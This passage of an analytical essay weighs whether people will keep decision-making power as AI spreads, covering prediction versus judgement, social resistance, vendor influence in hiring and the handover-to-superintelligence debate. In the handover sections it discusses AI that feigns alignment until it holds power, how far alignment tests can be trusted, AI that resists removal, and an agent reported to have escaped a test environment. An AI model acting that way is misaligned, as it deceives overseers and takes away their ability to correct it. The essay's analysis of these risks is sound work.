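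The original essay makes two predictions that could fail sooner: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly did either, that would cast doubt on the essay's claim that a person working with AI remains a match for AI. It would be a more direct refutation if firms in an ordinary, lightly regulated industry let AI agents choose their products and strategy, and then outperformed rivals that kept people in those roles. Neither slow diffusion nor the sandwich could explain that result.

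### Judgement as a complement to prediction

In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb give a reason to expect that cheaper AI will make human judgement more valuable. They treat AI as an improvement in prediction. By judgement they mean working out the payoffs, or how good or bad each possible outcome would be. This is narrower than the meaning used so far, which includes taking responsibility for the result. When one thing becomes cheap, people tend to want more of whatever they use with it, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. The argument depends on whether prediction and judgement go together in this way.

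In their model, a person chooses between a safe action, which has the same payoff whatever happens, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on events. Carrying an umbrella is a safe action. Suppose it is worth 6 points in any weather, because it is a nuisance but keeps its owner dry. Leaving it at home is worth 10 points on a dry day. On a wet day, leaving it is worth 0 to someone in old clothes and −20 to someone in a suit on the way to a job interview. The average payoffs then depend on the chance of rain:

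| Chance of rain | Carry it | Leave it, old clothes | Leave it, interview suit | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6 | 5 | −5 | Carry it |
| 30% | 6 | 7 | 1 | Depends on the clothes |
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 7 | Leave it |

In the middle row, for example, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 in old clothes and 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 in the suit.

Someone who knows only that it rains on half of all days should carry an umbrella whatever she is wearing. If a forecast then puts today's chance of rain at 30 per cent, whether she should carry it depends on her clothes. The better forecast has given her a reason to work out how bad getting wet would be, which the forecaster cannot tell her.

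The bottom row shows a limit to the argument. At 10 per cent she leaves the umbrella at home whatever she is wearing, and a forecast that was never wrong would tell her all she needed to know. Certainty makes judgement unnecessary when everyone who knew the outcome would make the same choice. In many important decisions, people could know the outcome and still disagree. If the bank knew exactly how many loans in a struggling town would default, its directors could still disagree about how much money it should be willing to lose there.

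Better prediction also changes which kind of judgement is useful. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the same economists, models a choice between a safe action and a risky one that may hide an opportunity or a cost. When prediction is poor, people choose the safe action by default, and judgement is useful if it reveals an opportunity that changes their minds. When a machine can tell them that the risky action looks better, that action becomes the default, and judgement is useful if it reveals a hidden cost. For example, when credit scores predict repayment poorly, a loan officer is most useful when she finds a good borrower whom the bank would have refused. When the scores predict repayment well, she is most useful when she finds a problem with a borrower who was approved on the basis of a score.

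Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult. When very many different situations could arise, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether better prediction also lets machines make the decisions.

AI agents make that second condition less likely to hold. An agent that can read the umbrella owner's calendar can find the interview, and it can estimate from her past choices how much she minds getting wet, so working out her payoffs becomes another prediction. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) writes that he has heard no explanation of why AI could not do any particular thing that people do, including managing other AI systems, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train a model on the recordings. Even the defenders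 of human control seem to expect some of this. According to a forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said in an interview that chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI in the foreseeable future. If this second-hand summary is accurate, the deciding layer of the sandwich is less secure than it looks.

Records of past choices are a poor guide to situations that nobody has faced before, and they cannot settle a disagreement between people who want different things. An AI model might correctly predict that a town council will vote to close a library, but the council must still hold the vote, and residents who object can hold only the councillors responsible. This is a better argument that people will keep formal authority than that they will keep real authority, since councillors who always follow the model's prediction no longer decide very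 much.

Even if judgement became more valuable, only a few people might exercise it. The bank might pay one excellent loan officer, whose judgement complements the software, three times as much and dismiss the other eleven.

The argument would fail if agents could set goals and trade-offs as well as people can. Firms could test this by letting agents propose both, having people correct only some of the proposals, and comparing how customers and owners judge the results. If the corrections made no difference over several years, or if employers paid less for people who set objectives as prediction became cheaper, judgement would no longer be a complement to prediction in the economists' sense.

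### Social resistance

Even if AI can spread quickly and make good decisions, people might refuse to let it. Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that speeds up the change, and proposes several social mechanisms that could redirect it.

People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Customers who wrongly believe that their bank is failing will withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause. But beliefs can also help AI to spread, since a manager who thinks automation is inevitable will buy it early.

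Beliefs have political effects once organisations adopt them. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy. The historical parallel is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, but thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled professionals. Narayanan warned AI researchers in his keynote that the political backlash will grow if they accept the automation of their own work without setting boundaries.

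In this account, lock-in, in which going back to an earlier arrangement costs too much to be practical, can work for either side. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a contest between incompatible railway gauges by law. The United States had more than twenty gauges in use before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Early decisions about AI could last just as long. A country that writes a human veto into its public services before AI agents arrive may keep it for decades, while one that builds the services around agents may be unable to add a veto later.

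Jedlička expects change to happen at different speeds in different places, because the European Union has stricter laws and stronger worker protection, the Chinese Communist Party controls the economy, and the American approach is largely voluntary. Human judgement is therefore unlikely to be displaced everywhere at once. Slower countries would still have people who know how to run things without AI, an advantage the paper does not discuss.

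The last two mechanisms are psychological. People form attachments to things that respond to them, and Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment in which children bonded with robots in their homes within days. Reactance works in the opposite direction, making people determined to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking away. The same person might grow fond of an AI companion but resent an AI supervisor.

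Jedlička thinks that these forces could produce a "social singularity", a point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to change its course. However, attachment, loyalist politics and lock-in around agents could also help AI to spread. The critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that human judgement would decline smoothly, but less reason to think that it would survive. Jedlička accepts that some paths end in disempowerment, that the drift could continue for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

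Those who expect competition to win can reply that resistance has to outlast it. Strikers run out of money and protesters go home, but a rival's lower costs persist. Resistance therefore has to win something that lasts without constant effort, such as a rule. A protest movement needs to be strong only until the rule is passed, and lock-in may then keep the rule in place, as it did the railway standard. But a rule requiring human decisions would be less secure than that standard if those decisions cost more than they save. Once every railway had converted, none had much to gain from a different gauge, whereas every firm would have a continuing reason to get round the rule, and firms in countries without the rule could ignore it.

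Jedlička's position is hard to refute because both quiet drift and sudden revolt would fit a future of many branches. The claim about resistance is easier to test. Resistance would have proved weaker than competition if AI openly took over decisions that most people wanted to keep in human hands, such as who gets a job or a welfare payment, and after ten or fifteen years of complaint no country had a lasting arrangement that returned them to people. Separately, Jedlička's expectation of uneven diffusion would be wrong if Europe, China and the United States, despite their very different laws, left the same decisions to AI at about the same time.

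## The case that the owners and sellers of AI would rule, not the AI

Every commercial AI system has an owner, a developer who trained it and a customer who configured it, and some writers expect the judgement that other people lose to pass to them. At the invented bank, the directors and a product team at the vendor would share the decision about how long to keep lending in a struggling town. The directors tell the agents how much risk to take, and the product team chose what the agents treat as a warning sign. The loan officers and the town would still lose influence, but to these people rather than to the agents.

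### Why the powerful look after everyone else

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason, and Drago and Laine expect it to weaken the second. One objection is that some work will stay human, since parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that someone has to fund the school, and nobody with money will have an economic reason to do so if the pupils will never earn any.

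Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, they compare the result to an oil-funded rentier state, but they expect people to stay at the top, at least for a while. AI companies would collect a fee on most economic activity, governments would tax those companies, and both would trade with whoever owns land, energy and factories. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest that a similar dependence on AI companies in rich countries would be a sign that the curse has begun.

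### What the oil states show

Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil does. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) used data going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own pasts, and found no resource curse. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012) reworked the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there has been a pronounced curse since about 1980. Its explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profit until governments of developing countries began to capture it in the 1970s.

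If that explanation is right, AI would free only those governments that can collect its profits. A country whose firms rent their AI from abroad would collect little of them, much like an oil producer in the 1950s. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that AI companies can move ownership of their software to low-tax countries, which could leave many governments with a shortfall instead of a windfall. They propose a tax on AI use, collected where the customer is, and want governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

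Even rulers who do collect the money behave very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. (Irwin and his colleagues list Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which seems inconsistent with this record.) *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) attributes such differences to fear. Oman's rulers faced subversive movements in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over.

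Rulers who do not need their people's work may still provide for them if they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone for long once AI could detect plots and drones could defeat an uprising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could rule with far fewer supporters. The oil comparison probably understates this danger, because rulers with oil money still need human soldiers.

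The comparison with oil probably overstates the danger in other respects. An AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead, whereas an oil field does not become obsolete when a neighbour discovers a better one. If several companies sell equally good models, prices fall and customers keep most of the gain. Institutions may also outlast the incentives behind them, as Norway's have so far. Simon Lermen, commenting on *The Intelligence Curse*, objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove that good institutions made the difference. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicts that established democracies will go on working for their citizens at least for a while, and quotes a best case that resembles a more unequal and "much richer Norway". In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul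 Carvalho treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as an unlikely but very damaging outcome (a tail risk).

### How one vendor could steer many decisions

A vendor can influence decisions without a government's help. Suppose its lending agents refuse, by default, any restaurant less than two years old. If nine in ten of a region's banks keep that default, the vendor has set the region's policy on new restaurants without any credit committee discussing it. The vendor can then change the policy at all those banks overnight with an update. It also sets the terms of access, including which uses it allows and which customers it may cut off, and a bank that can no longer lend without the agents has little choice but to accept new terms.

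There is little direct research on this question, and the closest evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The records cover 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 of the employer's current staff played the games. Employers influenced the result mainly by choosing those staff. Pymetrics designed the games, stored each applicant's results for 330 days and reused them for other employers, so one poor session could count against an applicant for most of a year. Employers typically rejected applicants whom the model did not recommend.

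Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average, so four independent decisions would have left roughly 3 per cent of applicants without one. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues found that, at every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than chance would predict. They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The comparison is imperfect because the jobs and countries differed, but it suggests that the shared vendor caused the excess.

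At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so the vendor had not shut anyone out completely. But people applying to a realistic range of jobs would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from every job below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The nearest evidence on updates comes from comparing language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from different developers in 76 occupations. Each model chose between two invented candidates for a job, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten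 models preferred the rival in most trials. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent.

Most of the increase probably came from the models getting better at recognising the same strong candidates. But eight of the ten models also moved against older people, and the average shift was 3.6 percentage points. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1 per cent of the older candidates and 14.5 per cent of the younger ones. The study contains no evidence that the developers intended this. A change in training can therefore alter a judgement for every customer at once, perhaps without anyone having chosen the new judgement.

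Buying from different vendors gives less protection than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen applicants independently.

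### Whether shared verdicts do harm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm uses either its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

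Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. Each additional pair in the wrong order makes a recruiter's ranking half as likely, and makes the algorithm's ranking 0.46 times as likely, so the algorithm is slightly better. A firm's average gain is then:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses a recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

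Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both switch, each ends up with 6.18 instead of 6.21, a loss of only about half a per cent in this example. If the shared ranking puts a weak candidate near the top, both firms act on the same mistake, whereas a second recruiter might have caught it. A much more accurate algorithm would remove the loss.

Later theoretical work is mostly reassuring about the overall loss of welfare. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on that loss in one such hiring market and concludes that the risk does not seem grave. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically if firms take into account that their rivals see the same scores, instead of all interviewing the same people.

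Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as a variety of algorithms would. They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information, because different assessments can correct one another. Combining many algorithms into one could remedy this, though they are unsure whether it is practical. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants who got jobs ended up at employers they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the applicants the model favoured had several offers to choose from.

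These arguments are about who gets hired and how good the choices are, so they don't settle the concern about power. A vendor could run a fair and accurate algorithm for years and then change it. Combining many algorithms into one might even give its operator more influence. Still, the hiring studies found shared mistakes and biases, and none found a vendor deliberately steering its customers.

### Aligned to whom?

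Vendors and owners would rule only if their systems kept doing what they wanted. In an online exchange, a critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* debated this with some of its authors. The critic accepts that most people could lose their influence without a coup while a small elite keeps its own, but doubts that the elite would lose power too. The critic argues that AI aligned with its owners would invest their money well and warn them truthfully when they were about to lose control. AI workers would be so cheap to copy that competition would push their wages down to the cost of running them, leaving the income from capital with human owners. The critic also thinks the leaders of the top companies and states could agree to stop in time, because there are only a few dozen of them. The critic guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration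 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One of the authors replied by asking whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it obeyed the American president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight. If it served the government as an institution, no person would be its master, and the people in office would only rubber-stamp its decisions. The author thinks the heads of large organisations are often already more like servants than masters. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the monarch, who once had a large say in them, now has almost none.

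Another participant objected that kings knew they were losing power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to those two. If owners of AI resisted as hard as Charles and James did, their loss of power would look more like an open takeover than a gradual one.

The critic asked why leaders would let their AI systems become loyal to the state instead of to them, and why an AI that really served the state would not pursue its official aims, such as protecting its people. These objections leave open the possibility of ordinary government. A good civil servant does not simply serve the minister or the ministry, but carries out lawful orders and refuses unlawful ones. Developers could try to build AI that does the same. But someone would have to decide what the AI should do when a president and a court disagree about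 the law, and courts and voters would need a way to check that it had obeyed. If the courts relied on the same vendor's AI for that check, the vendor might have more real authority than the president or the court.

The two sides also disagreed about whether ownership protects people. One author noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies, which were then private, and that people who live on their savings cannot go back to work if they lose the money. The critic replied that this would favour the investors who were allowed in, so humans would still hold power. Another author suggested that owners might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and then their AI does as it likes, because anyone who refused might fall behind in the meantime. The critic answered that a properly aligned AI would keep representing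 its owner, so the bargain already assumes misalignment. The author responded that even if faithful systems exist, they may lose to less faithful ones that perform better.

The critic therefore assumes that owners can get AI that is both loyal and competitive, and that they will act together when it warns them. The authors assume that owners who insist on loyal AI will fall behind their competitors, and that institutions have interests of their own which no leader fully controls. Developers could measure how much making AI loyal reduces its performance. It is harder to test in advance whether rival leaders would cooperate.

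A person could own an AI business without running it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation" to make it clear who is liable when AI agents cause harm. The law would require identifiable human owners, but an AI manager would hold a digital certificate that let it sign contracts, spend the company's money and give limited powers to other AI systems. The owner could collect the profits without understanding any of the manager's decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she would have real authority only if she could learn enough about the business to overrule the manager.

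## The case for handing decisions to AI on purpose

An owner who could never learn enough to overrule her AI manager might decide she is better off not trying, as long as the business does well. Some people who work on AI apply similar reasoning to a whole society. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They think that if such a system had better judgement than people and wished them well, people should let it decide, or that it will end up deciding regardless of what people prefer. Handover is a deliberate transfer of control over society's main decisions from people to AI, and support for it has recently acquired the name "handoverism".

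Few people have described what handover would look like. The blogger Scott Alexander has sketched five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, places them on a scale that starts with human control today. The scientist and writer Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks Alexander favours the God version, in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

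Discussions of handover often mix three claims: that it would be good, that it will happen, and that every other option is worse. People can hold one without the others. Teslo quotes a man building AI at one of the big labs who told her that handover was "not my preferred outcome". But he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, he saw no other option for humanity once it arrived, and he much preferred handover to everyone dying.

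### Whether handover would be good

The argument for handing decisions to AI starts with decisions whose results people can count. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, attributes the argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others, though Amodei rejects the position that the article links to him. The argument holds that once AI has proved better than every human expert at treating illness or averting catastrophes, people who insist on keeping control are being unreasonable and perhaps acting wrongly. Its proponents say that if statistics show driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, a doctor who insists on reading scans that software reads better is putting her patients at risk to protect her own role. If an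 AI could plan for epidemics better than officials do, officials who refused to step aside would be putting a whole country at risk for the same reason.

This works less well for much of what governments decide. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, but people want different things from decisions like the bank's lending in a struggling town, so no statistic could show that an AI had decided better. A wise AI might find fairer compromises than politicians do, but people who thought a compromise unfair could no longer vote out whoever had made it.

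People may also want to govern themselves even if an AI would do it better. Teslo asks what democracy would mean after a handover, and how most of humanity would have consented to one. A benevolent AI could consult people and leave many choices to them, but they would keep those choices only as long as the AI allowed it. A referendum could provide the consent of a majority of living voters, but later generations would have no vote on whether to continue.

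Alexander's version requires people to satisfy themselves first that the AI is aligned, and Teslo doubts that they ever could. An AI that wanted power for itself would have good reason to behave well until it had it. Suppose people are 90 per cent confident that an AI means well, and they use a test that a well-meaning AI passes 99 per cent of the time and a pretender passes 95 per cent of the time. A pass should raise their confidence to only 90.4 per cent. If the test instead caught nine pretenders in ten, a pass should raise it to about 98.9 per cent. So the case for handover depends on tests that pretenders would usually fail, and even then people would have to accept about a one in ninety chance of a permanent mistake.

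If handing rule to an AI proved to be a mistake, it would be permanent, because people could not remove an AI that planned better than they did and acted to stay in power. By contrast, a city can withdraw its driverless cars after a bad month. Supporters could ask for a trial period with a right to take control back, but people who can really do that have only delegated control. Those people would also have to keep the skills and institutions needed to govern without the AI.

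### Whether it is inevitable

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks much of the AI industry has accepted that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. He told a Harvard audience in October that this view is a "silent consensus" "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and urged them to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), in which he notes that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

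Competition is the best reason to think handover is inevitable. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who wrote that opposing handover is easy in principle, but that betting on the future of machines has been the best predictor of success for decades, and that organisations "converge to bringing it about faster" whatever their original goals. Competition explains why organisations adopt AI, but it is a weaker explanation of why they would give up control. Many firms that did well by investing in computing did so because their leaders chose to invest.

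In another post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo reports that some people building AI in San Francisco feel unable to stop and want an outside force to stop them. A rule binding them all might solve that problem, so their helplessness doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They recommend this scenario rather than predict it, but think it plausible enough to aim for.

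### Whether every alternative is worse

Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their scenario "the least bad plan we currently know of", and Teslo considers it the most concrete account of handover. Mowshowitz, who does not see handover as a solution, makes the strongest argument that the alternatives are worse. He writes that every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence at all. He sums up most AI companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". In his view, they know that people do not want handover but have nothing better to offer. They talk about doing something democratic and hope that they and their wiser AIs will eventually work out the details.

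One alternative Mowshowitz examines comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor and restrain other AI. Well-aligned systems would keep far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop them from becoming dangerous. Barak accepts that this will not happen on the current path. Mowshowitz adds that it would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set or implement.

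Any arrangement of this kind has to last, and one with a 98 per cent chance of surviving each year has only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving fifty years. But the same arithmetic applies to Mowshowitz's exception, an agreement not to build superintelligence, which would also have to hold every year in every country able to break it. He may be right that such an agreement is less doomed than the other options, but it is not obviously more stable.

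Even if Mowshowitz is right about all the alternatives, handover is the least bad option only if nobody can prevent superintelligence. The lab employee whom Teslo quotes believes nobody can, and his preference for handover depends on that prediction. A supporter could also argue that a well-meaning AI would rule better than the few owners and officials who might otherwise control it. That may be true, but those owners would probably be the ones certifying that the AI meant well.

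### The dispute of November and December 2026

*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is even more common inside the AI companies. Williams gives no survey or method behind the estimate, which makes it hard to interpret, because a researcher who expects handover and regrets it could count as a supporter or an opponent, depending on the question. Ball told Axios that handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but that not everyone who holds it thinks handover is good.

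OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of a handover to AI at a *New York Times* event on 18 November, speaking alongside the company's president, Greg Brockman. Mousicos (2026), in *Are We At Risk Of Letting AI Make Decisions?*, quotes him as saying that both men believe "people need to stay in control of the future". He described the opposing view as the belief that a gradual handover will or should happen, and called that "a terrible idea". This is a reply only to people who want a handover, not to those who merely expect one. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

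On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so readers cannot tell how many employees hold this view. She also quoted Amodei, who said publicly in February that where lives or safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". But he also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

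Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also accused the article of confusing letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. Axios stood by its report.

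Observers disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz thought the Axios framing was uncharitable and the denial was consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He also suspected that "top AI executives" in the article mostly meant OpenAI, a competitor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams did not believe the denial, arguing that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The February remark fits Amodei's distinction because it concerns particular kinds of tasks. The 2024 passage fits less well because deciding who gets what in an economy is a large part of governing, though Amodei presented the idea only as a possibility.

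Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes the more basic objection that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking people whether to build AI that could replace their labour. "No one voted for this", Lovely writes. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it gives Claude, but the company decided whether and how to use their answers. The objection applies equally to OpenAI and every other company trying to build such AI. The public would probably also support it, since Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a recent poll in which Americans did not find the industry's visions of an AI utopia desirable.

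On 30 November, Altman and Brockman set out their position more fully in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They do not say where that limit lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

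Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because requiring that people can monitor a model would rule out some models. But until someone defines the requirement and checks that labs meet it, each lab can decide for itself that it has complied.

### Whether refusing handover stops the drift

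According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman thinks control could pass to AI by accident or by design. Somebody would have to propose a deliberate handover, and other people could first argue about it, vote on it and demand evidence of the AI's motives. Commercial drift gives nobody that chance, because each buyer decides only whether to automate one more piece of work. A supporter of handover could fairly call drift more reckless, since it transfers decisions without anyone asking whether the AI deserves them.

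The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". That could happen even if no leader favoured handing decisions to AI.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is hard to apply to drift. At the hypothetical bank, drafting a loan policy is a task, and the directors can leave it to agents without thinking they have handed over any part of governing. If nine in ten of a region's banks do the same, the agents effectively decide which towns get credit.

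In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports Amodei's complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The complaint could apply to Anthropic too. According to Castro, Amodei acknowledges that all AI companies are building products that automate increasingly complex work, and Claude already does a growing share of Anthropic's own research.

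Some of Amodei's proposals would slow the displacement of human judgement. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, says he thinks some uses of AI may need to slow down or stop so that society has time to adapt. He also thinks people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, to maintain their understanding and control of what matters. A vendor could help by selling lending agents that process applications but do not draft the lending policy. The bank could then buy from a less scrupulous vendor, unless a rule applied to all vendors.

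OpenAI makes a similar point about its own industry, calling for shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. Constantin reports that in September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company's leaders can choose to stop developing a system, at least for a while.

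OpenAI's proposed limits, however, apply to how capable a model is, while drift depends on what customers let it do. The company suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but a model well within any limit on that score could still write a bank's loan policy. The pymetrics hiring models were far from superintelligent, yet employers typically let them screen out applicants.

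## How hard vendors push, and how far AI use has reached decisions

Employers let the pymetrics models reject applicants years before most firms had tried a chatbot, but one case can't show how common such decisions are today. That depends on the first three links of the chain: how hard vendors sell, how many buyers adopt, and how far use has moved from tasks to decisions. There is plenty of evidence about selling and adoption but much less about decisions, mainly because the statisticians who count AI users rarely ask whether a person or the AI makes the decision.

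### Push and pull

Vendors have made some of their cheapest offers to governments and students. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to American federal agencies for one dollar each for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week, and Google then charged 47 cents. In spring 2025 OpenAI had given American and Canadian college students its paid plan free until the end of May, which covered most final exams. A student who has written a term's essays with a tool will find it harder to give up when the free period ends, as the invented bank did after its free year of risk scores.

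Bundling AI with existing software leaves buyers less to decide. In January 2025 Google added its Gemini assistant to its office software for businesses, Microsoft added Copilot to Microsoft 365 home subscriptions, and both raised their prices. Australia's competition regulator later sued Microsoft, alleging that it had hidden from about 2.7 million customers that they could keep their old plan without Copilot.

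Some vendors charge by results. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has charged 99 cents for each query its AI agent resolves. The buyer pays nothing when the agent fails, so the purchase is easy to justify, but Intercom earns its fee only if the query never reaches a human employee. Other vendors market their software as a replacement for staff. The start-up Artisan put up "Stop Hiring Humans" billboards in San Francisco.

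Employers also push workers to use AI. In April 2025 the chief executive of Shopify, an e-commerce company, told managers to show that AI could not do a job before asking to hire someone for it, and said that AI use would count in performance reviews. Vendors see the resulting use as demand, even when it comes from employees who were ordered to use the tool and would rather not.

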